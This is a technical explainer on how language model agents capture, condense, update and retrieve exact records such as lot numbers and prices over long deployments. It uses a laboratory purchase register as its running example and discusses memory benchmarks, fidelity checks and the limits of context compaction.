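# Keeping exact records with language model agents over long deployments

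## What it means for an agent to keep an exact record

A language model agent is a language model that repeatedly reads text, calls a tool such as a search or a file editor, and reads the result until it has an answer. Ordinary software, which engineers call the harness, runs the model's tools, selects the text it reads and stores its files. Agents used to take one task at a time and start each one fresh, but many now stay in service for weeks or months and keep notes, ledgers and logs that later work depends on. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines this newer kind by persistence rather than continuous running, meaning that what the agent does today depends on state it built up earlier. Some of that state only has to be roughly right, but a price or a lot number has to be exact, and it is far from obvious that an agent can keep it exact for a year.

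### Why a model remembers nothing on its own

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay fixed while it is in use, so reading an invoice doesn't change them. An hour later, the model can use the invoice's contents only if the invoice, or something written about it, is in the text it is reading at that point.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The harness assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working folder and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call. If it replies with a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. When the user writes again, the new prompt includes all the earlier messages and tool calls. The model seems to remember the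 conversation because the harness sends it the transcript every time.

The interfaces that model companies sell to developers work the same way. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* instructs developers to send the full conversation history with each request, because the interface is stateless by default. Developers can write the earlier replies in that history themselves instead of using the model's. Anthropic and OpenAI can also store the conversation on their own servers (an Anthropic thread, still in beta, expires five minutes after its last request), but this changes little besides who stores the text. OpenAI still bills all the earlier text in a stored chain as input to each new response.

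The text can't grow forever because a model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens (pieces of words) that one request can hold, including the model's output. Bolin notes that an agent might fill it by making hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Before that happens, the harness has to drop text, move it elsewhere or replace it with a shorter version (compaction). Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* notes that these decisions are irreversible unless something outside the window keeps the original, and that it is hard to know in advance which tokens later turns will need. Anthropic's system keeps the original in an append-only log.

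An agent's memory, then, is text that someone or something wrote, that software stored and later found, and that the model read again.

### How agent memory developed

The first chatbots had no memory beyond their context window. The original GPT-4's window held 8,000 tokens, or about 140 chat messages, according to an early 2024 table in *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023). Two designs from 2023 set the pattern for later systems. *Generative Agents* (Park and colleagues, 2023) gave each of 25 characters in a simulated village a "memory stream", a timestamped list of everything the character had observed, and had the model periodically write "reflections" that drew general conclusions from it. *MemGPT* borrowed from operating systems, which move data between fast memory and disk. The model gets a warning when its window is, say, 70 per cent full and can save what matters by calling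 functions. When the window is full, the system evicts perhaps half of the messages and writes a new summary from the old summary and the evicted text. The evicted messages stay in a searchable database. *MemGPT* later became the Letta platform, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026). Today's agents keep records in plain files, database tables, vector stores (which encode each note as a list of numbers so that a search can find notes similar in meaning) or graphs of entities and relations. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) calls mixtures of these the norm in production.

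Much of this work was designed for conversation. *Generative Agents* ranks memories by the sum of their scores for recency, importance and relevance to the current situation. The model rates importance from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up, a college acceptance). Recency decays by a factor of 0.995 for every simulated hour since the last retrieval, so a memory not retrieved for thirty days keeps less than 3 per cent of its recency score. That seems a sensible way to make a simulated villager believable, but it would give a purchase of solvent in February about the same rank as everyday groceries.

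### Records and gist memories

A gist memory is a stored summary that is useful if roughly right. In an example from Du, a user corrects the date format on January 5, January 12 and February 1, and the agent reduces the three events to "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY". This summary is better than the full record for formatting the next letter, but the agent can no longer use it to find the day the user first complained.

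A record is a stored statement whose exact content matters later, such as an amount, a date, an identifier or a rule. The International Council on Archives' *Principles and Functional Requirements for Records in Electronic Office Environments* (2008) distinguishes records by their content, which is a fixed representation of a transaction. It contrasts them with the data in ordinary business systems, which people constantly update, and adds that not everything in such a system needs to become evidence. Similarly, an agent doesn't need to keep everything as an exact record. It can keep "this supplier tends to deliver late" as a gist memory, but it needs to keep the supplier's contractual delivery date exactly.

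Ding and colleagues warn that when an agent merges and shortens its stored notes, it can delete the exact identifier or date that a later action needs, even though the remaining summary still scores well on tests of overall recall.

### A purchase register and its five steps

Suppose a laboratory hands its purchase register to an agent. The agent reads delivery notes and invoices as they arrive, writes one entry per item, changes entries when suppliers send corrections, and answers questions from staff. At 20 entries a day, it writes 5,000 entries over 250 working days. Each entry has four fields (lot number, quantity, price and the supplier's terms), so the register holds 20,000 fields. If the agent got 99.9 per cent of them right, 20 would be wrong, and they would look just like the correct ones.

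The register's size also matters. Packer and colleagues assume that an average chat message is about 50 tokens. If each entry is that long, the 5,000 entries in the finished register come to 250,000 tokens, and if each entry is based on 1,000 tokens of paperwork, the paperwork adds five million. In practice, the agent will mostly work from the parts of this material that it gets through a search or a summary.

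For example, a German supplier delivers lot 00417 in February with the quantity written as "1.500 g", which means 1,500 grams because German usually marks thousands with a point. The delivery goes through the system in five steps.

1. **Capture.** The agent reads the delivery note and writes an entry.
2. **Condense.** The harness replaces the morning's working text with a summary, or the agent merges old notes into a monthly overview.
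3. **Update.** The supplier corrects the price, and the agent changes what it has stored.
4. **Retrieve.** In November the manufacturer recalls the lot, someone asks whether the laboratory has any, and a search returns some entries.
5. **Report.** The model reads those entries and writes an answer.

Other papers divide the path differently. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) divides it into four operations (extraction, updating, retrieval and question answering), and Ding and colleagues use ten, including audit and rollback. Dividing the path is useful because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a wrong final answer doesn't identify its cause, and each cause needs a different repair. For example, if the agent wrongly reports in November that the laboratory bought 1.5 grams, it may have misread the note in February, corrupted a correct entry in June, or misread a correct entry when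 answering.

The steps also repeat. Condensing and updating may happen to the same entry many times, and Du's formula for the process shows why this is a worry:

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

Here $M_t$ is the store at step $t$, $x_t$ the new input, $a_t$ the agent's action, $o_t$ the feedback from its surroundings and $r_t$ any reward signal. $U$ is the update, and Du stresses that it does more than append. It also summarises, removes duplicates, settles contradictions and sometimes deletes. Because each store is computed from the previous one, an error in $M_t$ is part of the input to every later update until something removes it. If $U$ has discarded the original text, the store no longer contains anything that could be used to correct the error.

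### Three levels of fidelity

Fidelity is how closely what the agent stores or reports matches the source. People use "exact" to mean at least three things here, and the German quantity shows how they differ. The example assumes that the register is in English and that its readers read a point as a decimal point.

| Stored text | Identical bytes | Identical value | Same meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
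| 1.500 g | yes | no | no |
| 1500 g | no | yes | yes |
| about one and a half kilos | no | no | yes, roughly |

Copying characters exactly preserves a value only if the conventions for reading them are copied too. Here the conventions were left on the delivery note, so the exact copy is the misleading one.

Comparing bytes is easy because a program can do it without understanding what they mean. Comparing values takes a rule for each field. Prices of 240 and 240.00 euros are equal. Lots 417 and 00417 are equal as numbers, but a lot number is an identifier, and a supplier's system may well reject the short form. Comparing meanings takes a person or another model, and they can disagree about whether "payable monthly" means the same as "30 days net".

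Different fields in the register need different levels of exactness. Quantity and price must keep the same values, while the lot number must keep the same characters. The supplier's terms are harder to record exactly because they are prose, and one word can change their meaning, such as "unopened", or "from delivery" instead of "from invoice". It is safest to keep the original wording and put any extracted values beside it.

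### What records managers ask for

Fidelity is a measure of how closely an entry matches its source. Records managers have further criteria, which also apply well to agents. The first part of the international standard ISO 15489, *Information and documentation* (2016), lists authenticity, reliability, integrity and usability as the four characteristics of an authoritative record. In the standard, "agent" means any person or group that handles records, and can include software that routinely does this work.

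A record is authentic if it can be proven to be what it purports to be, and to come from the stated author at the stated time. For the register, this means that every entry carries its source document, its time of writing, and the agent and model that wrote it. The harness should stamp these details on the entry because the model is not a reliable source for them. The model has no clock and can get the date only from the harness. A reply labelled as the model's own is also weak evidence of authorship, because developers can write such replies themselves.

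A record is reliable if people can trust it as a full and accurate representation of the facts. ISO adds that someone with direct knowledge of the event, or a system routinely used for the transaction, should create the record at the time or soon afterwards. An agent recording an invoice, for example, would write the entry while the invoice is still in its context window, rather than in the evening from a summary of the day.

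The Digital Preservation Coalition, a digital archiving organisation, describes integrity as being complete and unaltered, with any authorised additions indicated and traceable. The kind of update Du describes can conflict with this. If the agent replaces a price without leaving a trace, the record loses its integrity even when the new price is right, because nobody can see that there was an old one.

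Usability, the simplest of the four requirements, means that staff must be able to locate, retrieve and read the record in reasonable time. Even a flawless entry for lot 00417 doesn't help staff if a search for "417" doesn't return it.

An agent can satisfy some of these and fail the rest. For example, it could record 1.5 grams in February, stamp the entry correctly, protect it from every later change, and produce it immediately when asked.

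### Four ways an entry can be wrong

An entry can be missing, distorted, invented or out of date. Research papers use other categories too, but most of them fit these four. Chen and colleagues list fabrication, errors, conflicts and omissions, and also treat outdated memories as a fault. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) lists outdated, fabricated and conflated memories. When two entries conflict about the same fact at the same date, at least one of them is distorted, invented or out of date. A conflated entry, such as one that combines the lot number of one delivery with the price of another, is distorted.

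A missing entry leaves nothing in the register to look at, so the only way to find the gap is to count the entries or compare them with the invoices. Distorted and invented entries both look ordinary, but a distorted entry has a source document that disagrees with it, while an invented entry has no source document. Chen and colleagues illustrate distortion with an assistant that misremembers a user's friends as Linda and Mark. The user corrects the names to Linda and Joseph, but the memory system stores the assistant's mistaken "Mark" instead of the correction.

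The same four words describe answers as well as entries. An agent can keep a correct register and still give a price that appears nowhere in it or that contradicts the entry, which is called hallucinated recall.

An outdated entry is hard to catch because it was once correct. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, observe that outdated knowledge often fails without any visible sign and can still be highly relevant in meaning to a query, so a similarity search may keep returning it. Checking the entry against its original source doesn't reveal the error. For example, an outdated price still matches the old invoice, so someone has to compare it with the newer price list to find the error.

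## Capturing information as stored entries

Capture starts with sorting a document's contents into records and gist memories. Records include amounts, dates and identifiers, as well as prohibitions ("do not store above 8 °C") and commitments ("we replace damaged bottles free of charge"), where changing one word can change what someone is allowed or obliged to do.

Ordinary software can do some of the sorting. *Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) describes a memory system in which code scans each message for dates, sums of money, version numbers, identifiers, percentages and quoted strings before a model extracts anything. Code can recognise these by their format, but most prohibitions and commitments have no recognisable format. When Joshi audited 143 samples, 67.4 per cent of the facts the model proposed contained no value of the kind the code looks for.

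An (2026), in *Fidelity Before Structure*, gives the example of a programmer who tells an assistant to use type hints (notes in code about what kind of data it expects) "everywhere". A summary turns this into "the user prefers type hints", which drops the scope of the instruction and makes it sound optional. In An's test on artificial conversations, GPT-4o-mini's answers to questions about such constraints were exact matches 14 per cent of the time when it worked from summaries, and 91 per cent when it could retrieve the original words.

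### Choosing before the question is known

Published extraction prompts differ a lot in how much they tell a model to store. The prompt in *PSD* (2026) limits the model to five memories per stretch of conversation, recommends three or four, and forbids copying text directly. The prompt in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) allows six facts for every 256 tokens but requires exact names, dates and serial numbers. The prompt in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) requests every meaningful piece of information and warns that a missed fact is "lost forever".

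That warning is accurate if the system keeps only the extracted facts. Suppose a delivery note lists seven lots and the agent writes one memory for each. A limit of five memories per note would lose at least two lots, and the model can't predict in February which lot the manufacturer will recall in November. Selecting facts at capture is therefore risky because, as Joshi points out, no later search can recover a detail that the extractor discarded.

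An measured how much accuracy is lost when a system stores extracted entries instead of the original text, changing only what was stored. One version cut each conversation into verbatim chunks of 512 characters. The other had GPT-4o-mini extract typed entries such as facts, decisions and events. Both used the same search, and GPT-4o wrote the answers. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of ten long conversations, the system answered 43.9 per cent of questions correctly from chunks and 28.0 per cent from extracted entries. On LongMemEval-S, where each question comes with a history of about 115,000 tokens, the figures were 67.4 and 45.4 per cent. On LoCoMo, storing both did about as well as storing chunks alone.

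Sharma and Lall (2026), in *When Does Selection Replace Extraction?*, found a much smaller gap. When GPT-4o-mini read only a few stored items per question, raw conversation turns did about as well as the facts their own system had extracted, and cost about 3,000 times less to write. When it read more items, the extracted facts did better. Their system keeps a source quotation with every fact, which they see as one reason for the smaller gap.

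A purchase register is an easier case than a conversation because the laboratory knows in advance that it will need the lot, quantity, price and terms. An also tested a similar case by planting facts that each fitted one of the extractor's categories and asking questions that combined two or three of them. Answers based on the extracted entries passed on 81 per cent of the questions, compared with about 25 per cent for answers based on the chunks, though An cautions that details of the search strongly affected these scores. I don't expect extraction to lose much from four known fields, but it may lose other details on the page, such as a storage temperature that nobody needs until a freezer fails.

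### From a passage to a stored entry

To extract entries, the harness gives a model a passage and an extraction prompt. The model returns a list of proposed entries, written as free sentences or as values in fixed fields. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks*, the model writes each fact so that it makes sense without the original conversation. This helps later readers, but the model must work out what every "it" or "the same price as before" refers to, and it can get this wrong. In one of Sharma and Lall's examples, the system extracted the right fact but stored it under the wrong speaker.

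Next, the harness searches the store for similar entries and shows them to the model beside the new one. The model decides whether the harness should add the new entry, update an existing one or do nothing. *MemArbiter* (2026) puts checks for validity and duplicates before this decision, and can reject a proposal, merge it with an existing entry, overwrite an outdated entry or insert a new one. Wrongly matching two entries can do as much damage as misreading a number. If the laboratory receives two identical deliveries in a week, the agent may mistake the note about the second delivery for a duplicate and store nothing.

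Finally, the harness writes the entry. It should also write a provenance link recording the entry's source. *Memory-R2* (2026) has the model tag every extracted fact with the identifier of its source turn, so that later software can trace the fact to that turn. For a delivery note, the harness can attach the document's identifier itself and have the model supply only the page and line.

The model may also lose the conditions attached to a fact. In *MemFail*, Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) gave memory systems a story about a man called Thorne who builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The retrieved entries mentioned the automatons and a motivation chart, but not the threshold. In a register, the same error would turn "5 per cent discount on orders of ten or more" into "5 per cent discount". Garg and colleagues found that using a stronger model inside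 the memory system generally didn't improve results and sometimes made them worse. They also found that Mem0, a system in which the model stores facts through tool calls, made too few calls on long passages to capture every detail.

### What HaluMem measured

HaluMem, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, tests extraction, updating and question answering separately. The researchers invented 20 users, planned how their careers, health and preferences would change, and generated dialogues with an assistant to match. The medium-length version has 30,073 rounds of dialogue, with about 160,000 tokens per user. It comes with 3,467 questions and 14,948 "memory points", the entries a system should end up with. The long version keeps the same questions and memory points but adds irrelevant conversation until each user has about a million tokens.

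After each session, the benchmark checks three things:

- **Extraction.** Recall is the share of the expected entries that the system stored correctly. Accuracy is an average score over everything it stored, including entries that nobody expected. The benchmark also counts how often a system ignores false statements that the assistant made and the user never confirmed.
- **Updating.** The benchmark looks up the ten stored entries most relevant to each expected change and counts the changes that the system made correctly, made wrongly or missed.
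- **Question answering.** GPT-4o answers each question from the 20 most relevant entries.

GPT-4o also did the grading. Each cell in the table shows the percentage for the medium version, followed by the percentage for the long version.

| System | Extraction recall | Extraction accuracy | Updates correct | Answers correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mem0 | 42.9 / 3.2 | 60.9 / 46.0 | 25.5 / 1.5 | 53.0 / 28.1 |
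| Mem0-Graph | 43.3 / 2.2 | 61.9 / 41.3 | 24.5 / 1.5 | 54.7 / 32.4 |
| Memobase | 14.6 / 6.2 | 32.3 / 25.6 | 5.2 / 4.1 | 35.3 / 33.6 |
| MemOS | 74.1 / 81.9 | 59.6 / 43.8 | 62.1 / 65.3 | 67.2 / 64.4 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 / 53.0 | 60.8 / 29.7 | 16.4 / 17.0 | 54.1 / 53.8 |
| Zep | not measurable | not measurable | 47.3 / 37.4 | 55.5 / 50.2 |

(Zep has no function that lists all the entries from one session.)

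MemOS has the best recall partly because it stores so much. On the medium version of the benchmark, it wrote 71,793 entries, nearly five times as many as expected, and it ignored only 45 per cent of the assistant's false statements. Memobase ignored 81 per cent of them, but it also missed most of the true ones. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for another system, AtomMem, which had the highest extraction accuracy in the paper's comparison but missed most of the useful memories.

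Errors at extraction cause errors in later stages. If a system never stored a user's old job, it has nothing to update when the user gets a new one, and Chen and colleagues give this as the main reason why most systems missed more than half of the updates. All the systems made wrong updates less than 2 per cent of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability because so few updates reached that stage. Adding irrelevant conversation lowered Mem0's scores at every stage, with recall falling from 42.9 to 3.2 per cent, correct updates from 25.5 to 1.5 per cent, and correct answers from 53.0 to 28.1 per cent.

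However, a system that extracts information well may still update its entries poorly. In a later comparison in *DeltaMem* (2026), a system called LightMem scored 70.8 on HaluMem's combined extraction measure, above Mem0's 57.3, but made only 7.4 per cent of the updates correctly.

There are several reasons to be careful with these scores. Employees of MemTensor, which makes the top-ranked system, MemOS, co-wrote HaluMem. The data and code are public, so others can check the ranking. Human annotators judged 95.7 per cent of the sampled material correct, which makes small differences near the top of the scale hard to interpret. According to *Mnemon* (2026), the grader counts an answer that adds details beyond the reference as a hallucination, so some "hallucinated" answers may be true. Each question also appears only in the session that first makes it answerable, as *Route to Remember* (2026)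 notes, so HaluMem doesn't test whether a fact survives for months. Its conversations cover users' jobs and hobbies, which is quite different from processing invoices.

Newer systems do much better at extraction. In April, *MemReader* (2026) reported 96.6 per cent recall and 94.6 per cent correct updates on the medium version for its MemReader-4B-GRPO model, although MemOS still answered more questions correctly in the same comparison. By July, *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* reported 73.1 per cent correct answers for MOSAIC (2026). *Mnemon*, with GPT-4.1-mini answering, got 73.3 per cent in September and ranked only eighth of 13 systems. The low recall in 2025 was therefore a fault of the systems tested then, and better designs have mostly fixed it for this kind of conversation. Even 96.6 per cent recall is too low for a register, because an agent that missed 3.4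 per cent of 5,000 purchases would leave 170 of them without an entry.

### Whether the history supports a new entry

HaluMem compares entries with a list of correct answers, but a working agent has only the earlier text. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, tested whether that text supports what a system writes. They took 400 unedited entries, half from LoCoMo conversations and half from HaluMem, and judged each one twice. The first judgement used only the passages that the writing model had cited. The second also used as many as 12 passages that a keyword search found in the earlier history, with a limit of 16 passages in total. Neither used text from after the entry was written.

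Each entry was split into the claims, relations and qualifications that must all hold for it to be true. For example, "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" requires evidence that the user moved to Boston, that the user had a new job, and that the job was the reason for the move. Two model instances labelled each part independently, and a third settled disagreements without being shown which instance had given which label. Human reviewers agreed with 96 per cent of the labels in a sample.

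The citations alone were insufficient for 42.5 per cent of the LoCoMo entries and 51.0 per cent of the HaluMem entries. The wider history supported about 60 per cent of those, so the writer had often got the fact right but cited too little. A checker that reads only the citations can then reject a valid entry. For example, the agent might cite an invoice for the quantity but forget to cite the delivery note that gives the lot number. Among valid entries whose support lay partly outside the citations, Gemma-4-31B accepted 58.0 per cent when given only the citations and 95.5 per cent when given the wider history.

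Showing judges more of the conversation can also reveal an error that they would miss from an entry's citations alone. In one conversation, Tim says he is learning the violin and, separately, that he has been playing the piano again for about four months. The system stored that Tim had been learning the violin for about four months. The judges passed this entry when they saw only its citations and failed it when they saw more of the conversation.

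The models that Liu and Zhao tested as checkers were much worse at rejecting bad entries than at keeping good ones. Of the 391 entries with a settled label, 78 were unsupported or contradicted, and the checkers accepted between 59 and 90 per cent of these, depending on the model and method. Gemma and Llama-3.3-70B accepted more of them when given more history. In a controlled test with the supporting facts spread over several passages, Qwen3-30B caught only 8.6 per cent of false combinations when it judged the entry as a whole. The plausible facts seem to have misled the model, because it accepted far fewer false entries when the researchers replaced those facts with irrelevant text of the same length.

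Asking for more careful checking can also make a checker reject valid entries. When Liu and Zhao added four true statements for the checker to verify alongside a valid entry, Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 93.3 to 2.6 per cent, while Qwen's barely moved (99.4 to 98.1). They also found that replacing a correct entry with a distorted one raised the failure rate of later answers by 84 to 93 percentage points on the questions the distortion affected. Removing a needed entry was about as harmful, so a strict checker can also cause failures by rejecting valid entries.

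### Safeguards when writing

The other safeguards depend on keeping the source passage verbatim. Joshi's system stores each message unchanged before the model extracts anything, and treats extracted facts as an index to the messages. If a fact is missing or wrong, someone can extract it again, though the agent may use the wrong entry until then. Garg and colleagues found that keeping verbatim text removed summary errors but made facts scattered over several conversations harder to find. For a register, the laboratory can keep both the documents and the entries. Verbatim storage also can't detect an error in the document itself, since, as Joshi notes, a link to a source shows where a claim came from, not that it is true.

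Typed fields with validation let the harness reject an entry if its date isn't a valid date or its price is blank. They also make some omissions easier to notice, because an empty required field is more obvious than a clause missing from a paragraph. Joshi's system also compares values with the source. It accepts a fact only if the source passage shares enough of its wording, mentions its subject, contains any dates, amounts or identifiers it states, and agrees with it about negation and uncertainty. In Joshi's audit, these checks rejected 11 of 132 proposed facts, most often because the wording overlapped too little or the model had invented a value.

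Copying values by code is stricter still. The model gives the location of the price, and a program copies the characters from there, so the model can't swap two digits while retyping them. The model can still give the wrong location. The program must also handle the supplier's number format, or it will copy "1.500 g", meaning 1,500 grams, into an English register, where it reads as 1.5 grams.

A second model can check meaning, which simple code can't do. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, ask a model $K$ times how well the source text $c$ supports a proposed entry $m$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and average the scores:

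$$\hat{p}(m \mid c) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k$$

The system stores an entry only if the average over several queries reaches a threshold. Zhang and Li recommend five queries and a threshold of 0.7. For a test on LoCoMo conversations, they took 50 facts and made a false copy of each by changing one detail, such as Sweden to Germany. With Qwen2.5-32B as the checker, 34.1 per cent of the admitted facts were false, down from 50 per cent with no check. The checker also rejected 42 per cent of the true facts, so it admitted 29 true facts and 15 false ones. On short artificial documents, only 1.2 per cent of the admitted facts were false and the checker rejected no true ones. Zhang and Li treat this result as an upper bound on the method's performance, and conclude that the method suits documents and tool output better than conversation. That is encouraging for delivery notes, but the five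 artificial texts were much tidier than real paperwork.

Human approval is the most labor-intensive safeguard, but it is feasible at 20 entries a day, which would take a person 40 minutes at two minutes each. If the harness sent a person only the rejected entries, there would be fewer than two a day at the rate in Joshi's audit, but nobody would look at wrong entries that had passed. A reasonable compromise is to have a person approve every entry that contains a prohibition, a commitment, or an amount above some limit, and to have someone check a sample of the rest later.

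### One purchase order

Suppose the laboratory sends a supplier this order, with the condition "No substitutes without written approval."

| Line | Item | Bottles | Price each | Line total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Acetone, 2.5 litres | 12 | €48.50 | €582.00 |
| 2 | Ethanol, 2.5 litres | 21 | €45.80 | €961.80 |

The harness saves the order unchanged and gives it an identifier. The agent reads the order and proposes an entry for line 1, with 12 bottles of acetone at €45.80 each and the condition "no substitutes without approval". It has taken the price from the ethanol line and dropped the word "written" from the condition.

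The wrong price passes both a typed field and a check that the value occurs in the source, because €45.80 is a valid price and appears there. A second model might catch the error, but the entry combines two true details into a false one, as with Tim's violin, and Liu and Zhao's checkers were bad at catching such errors. Simple arithmetic does catch it. Twelve bottles at €45.80 cost €549.60, but the order lists €582.00, so the harness rejects the entry. Copying the price by code would have prevented the error if the model had pointed to the price on line 1.

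The agent's version of the condition leaves out the word "written", and arithmetic can't restore it. The harness should instead copy the whole condition from the order, and a person should approve it, because a telephone call would satisfy the shortened condition but not the real one. The harness then stores the corrected entry with a link to line 1 of the order. If the agent proposes no entry for the ethanol, checks on proposed entries can't detect the omission, so the harness also has to compare the number of lines on the order with the number of stored entries.

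## Condensing the working context during a long task

Even if the agent captures every entry correctly, its context window keeps filling. The laboratory's paperwork comes to about 20,000 tokens a day, and the agent's searches, drafts and tool results add more. Before the window is full, the harness has to compact the older text, and the model then works from the shorter version.

### What happens during a compaction

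The harness counts tokens to decide when to compact the conversation. Codex compacts when the count crosses a threshold somewhat below the model's context window, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) notes that most harnesses wait until the window is 90 to 95 per cent full. Some start much earlier because models use information less well as their input grows, even when it still contains everything relevant. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites advice from Anthropic to compact at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work.

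Next, the harness adds an instruction to the end of the conversation and has a model write a summary. Salle and colleagues, using the open-source agent OpenCode, prompted the model to describe what the agent has done, what it is working on, which files it is changing, what comes next, and which technical decisions it made and why. They also prompted it to include user requests, constraints and preferences that should persist.

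The harness then builds a new context around the summary, and systems differ in what they carry over word for word. In Salle and colleagues' set-up, the new context held the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the summary and an instruction to continue. It included the user's first message, which set the task, only as far as the summary restated it. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the last two turns. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the system prompt and the original task.

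After compaction, the model no longer sees the full transcript. Many harnesses store it, but they don't write a fresh summary from it for each question, because that would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that condensing 800,000 tokens of history to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. Harnesses carry the existing summary forward instead, so the next compaction starts from text that is already missing some information. Codex warns users that repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

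Suppose the laboratory manager tells the agent on the first morning, "Never enter a price from an email until I have confirmed it." If the first summary omits this instruction, the second can't restore it.

### Other ways to make room

Tirmazi and colleagues divide the methods for condensing context into selection, which keeps some of the original pieces, and generation, which writes new text. Generation can omit or alter a price, but selection that keeps whole messages can only omit one.

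The simplest method is to drop the oldest messages. A less drastic one clears old tool output. In Salle and colleagues' version, the harness keeps roughly the last 40,000 tokens of tool output and replaces anything older with a short placeholder, but leaves the tool's name and arguments in place. If the text of a delivery note has been cleared, the agent can still see that it opened the file, and can open it again.

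In *Beyond Compaction*, Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) have the agent label each stretch of its work as exploration or action as it goes, and list the explorations that each action relied on. When the context exceeds its budget, a fixed program removes the oldest finished actions first, since their effects are already in the files, and then any exploration that no remaining action depends on. It never removes user messages. One agent completed 89 tasks in a single session of 80 million tokens, with no measurable loss of accuracy compared with separate sessions. The method relies on the labels, so if the agent omits a dependency, the program may remove something the agent still needs.

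Other systems keep the old context available. The harness can write the full history to a file and give the agent its location. *KVMEM* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores the numerical state that the model computed when it first processed the text, and later reloads the relevant blocks so the model doesn't have to process them again. On a set of long programming tasks, this raised the success rate of Qwen3.8-27B from 43.8 per cent with compaction alone to 48.4 per cent.

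The timing of compaction also matters. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a search agent that had to verify four facts before answering. A harness that summarised at fixed intervals erased facts the agent had already verified, and the agent guessed. When the model instead checked a short list of conditions, such as whether it had just finished a sub-task, it compacted after each verified fact and answered correctly.

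Developers can also train a model to write better summaries. *CompactionRL* rewards the model for finishing a task and applies the same reward to the summaries it wrote during the task. This raised GLM-4.7-Flash's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, by 5.5 points to 56.0 per cent. A separate test changed only the model that wrote the summaries, and scores ranged from 49.0 to 55.5 per cent. The reward depends only on whether the task succeeds, so this training does little to teach the model to preserve a rule that the task's tests don't check.

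### The counting argument

However good the summariser is, a short summary of a large register must lose information. Suppose each of the 5,000 entries holds a five-digit lot number, a price below €10,000 and a quantity from 1 to 12. That allows 100,000 × 1,000,000 × 12 combinations, and if all are equally likely, it takes about 40 bits to specify one. The whole register needs

$$5{,}000 \times 40 = 200{,}000 \text{ bits.}$$

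A summary of $B$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens can carry at most $B \log_2 V$ bits. With a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, so a 2,000-token summary holds at most

$$2{,}000 \times 17 = 34{,}000 \text{ bits.}$$

There are far more possible registers than possible summaries, so different registers must sometimes produce the same summary. Suppose two registers that differ only in the price of lot 00417 produce the same summary. A model asked for that price reads the same text in both cases, so it can't reliably give the right answer in both. Chai and colleagues make this argument about any compaction that loses information.

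The summary has room for at most 850 of the 5,000 entries, and in practice for far fewer, because readable English uses only a tiny share of the possible token sequences. Real registers need fewer bits than this example because they are more predictable. For example, a laboratory buys the same solvent at the same price many times. But to benefit, the summariser would have to exploit those regularities exactly. In *Facts as First Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) argue that summaries tend instead to keep general patterns and discard specific numbers and exceptions first. In their example, a summary records that a drug works against several related enzymes but loses the figures for how strongly it acts on each.

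The space needed depends on the question. A Bloom filter, a compact array of bits that ordinary software uses to test whether an item belongs to a set, could store all 5,000 lot numbers in 34,000 bits. It would never miss a lot that the laboratory has, but would wrongly report about 4 per cent of other lots as present. That would be accurate enough for a first check after a recall, although the filter couldn't supply a price.

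Tirmazi and colleagues tested whether a model's summary comes close to this. They put 15,000 items in the context of Anthropic's compaction service and told it that the summary would be used only to check whether particular items were in the set. The answers were close to random guessing and much worse than those of a Bloom filter of the same size. A control experiment showed that the compaction had caused the errors.

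The counting argument applies only to answers the agent gives from the summary alone. If the register is in a file, the agent can look up the price there, provided it knows that the file exists and that it should look.

### Steady scores and missing rules

Most agents work with files, so the loss may not matter much in practice. Salle and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex, all since replaced by newer models. The long tasks involved reproducing research papers (PaperBench), rebuilding programs from scratch (ProgramBench) and improving small language models (PostTrainBench).

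The researchers first varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, Claude Opus 4.6 compacted about 5 times per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times. At the highest, each averaged two or fewer. Gemini rarely compacted at any threshold, so its results provide little evidence about compaction.

The threshold made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller context window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench with a threshold of 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 with 260,000 or more, but its ProgramBench scores stayed roughly level. The PostTrainBench scores varied too much to support a conclusion.

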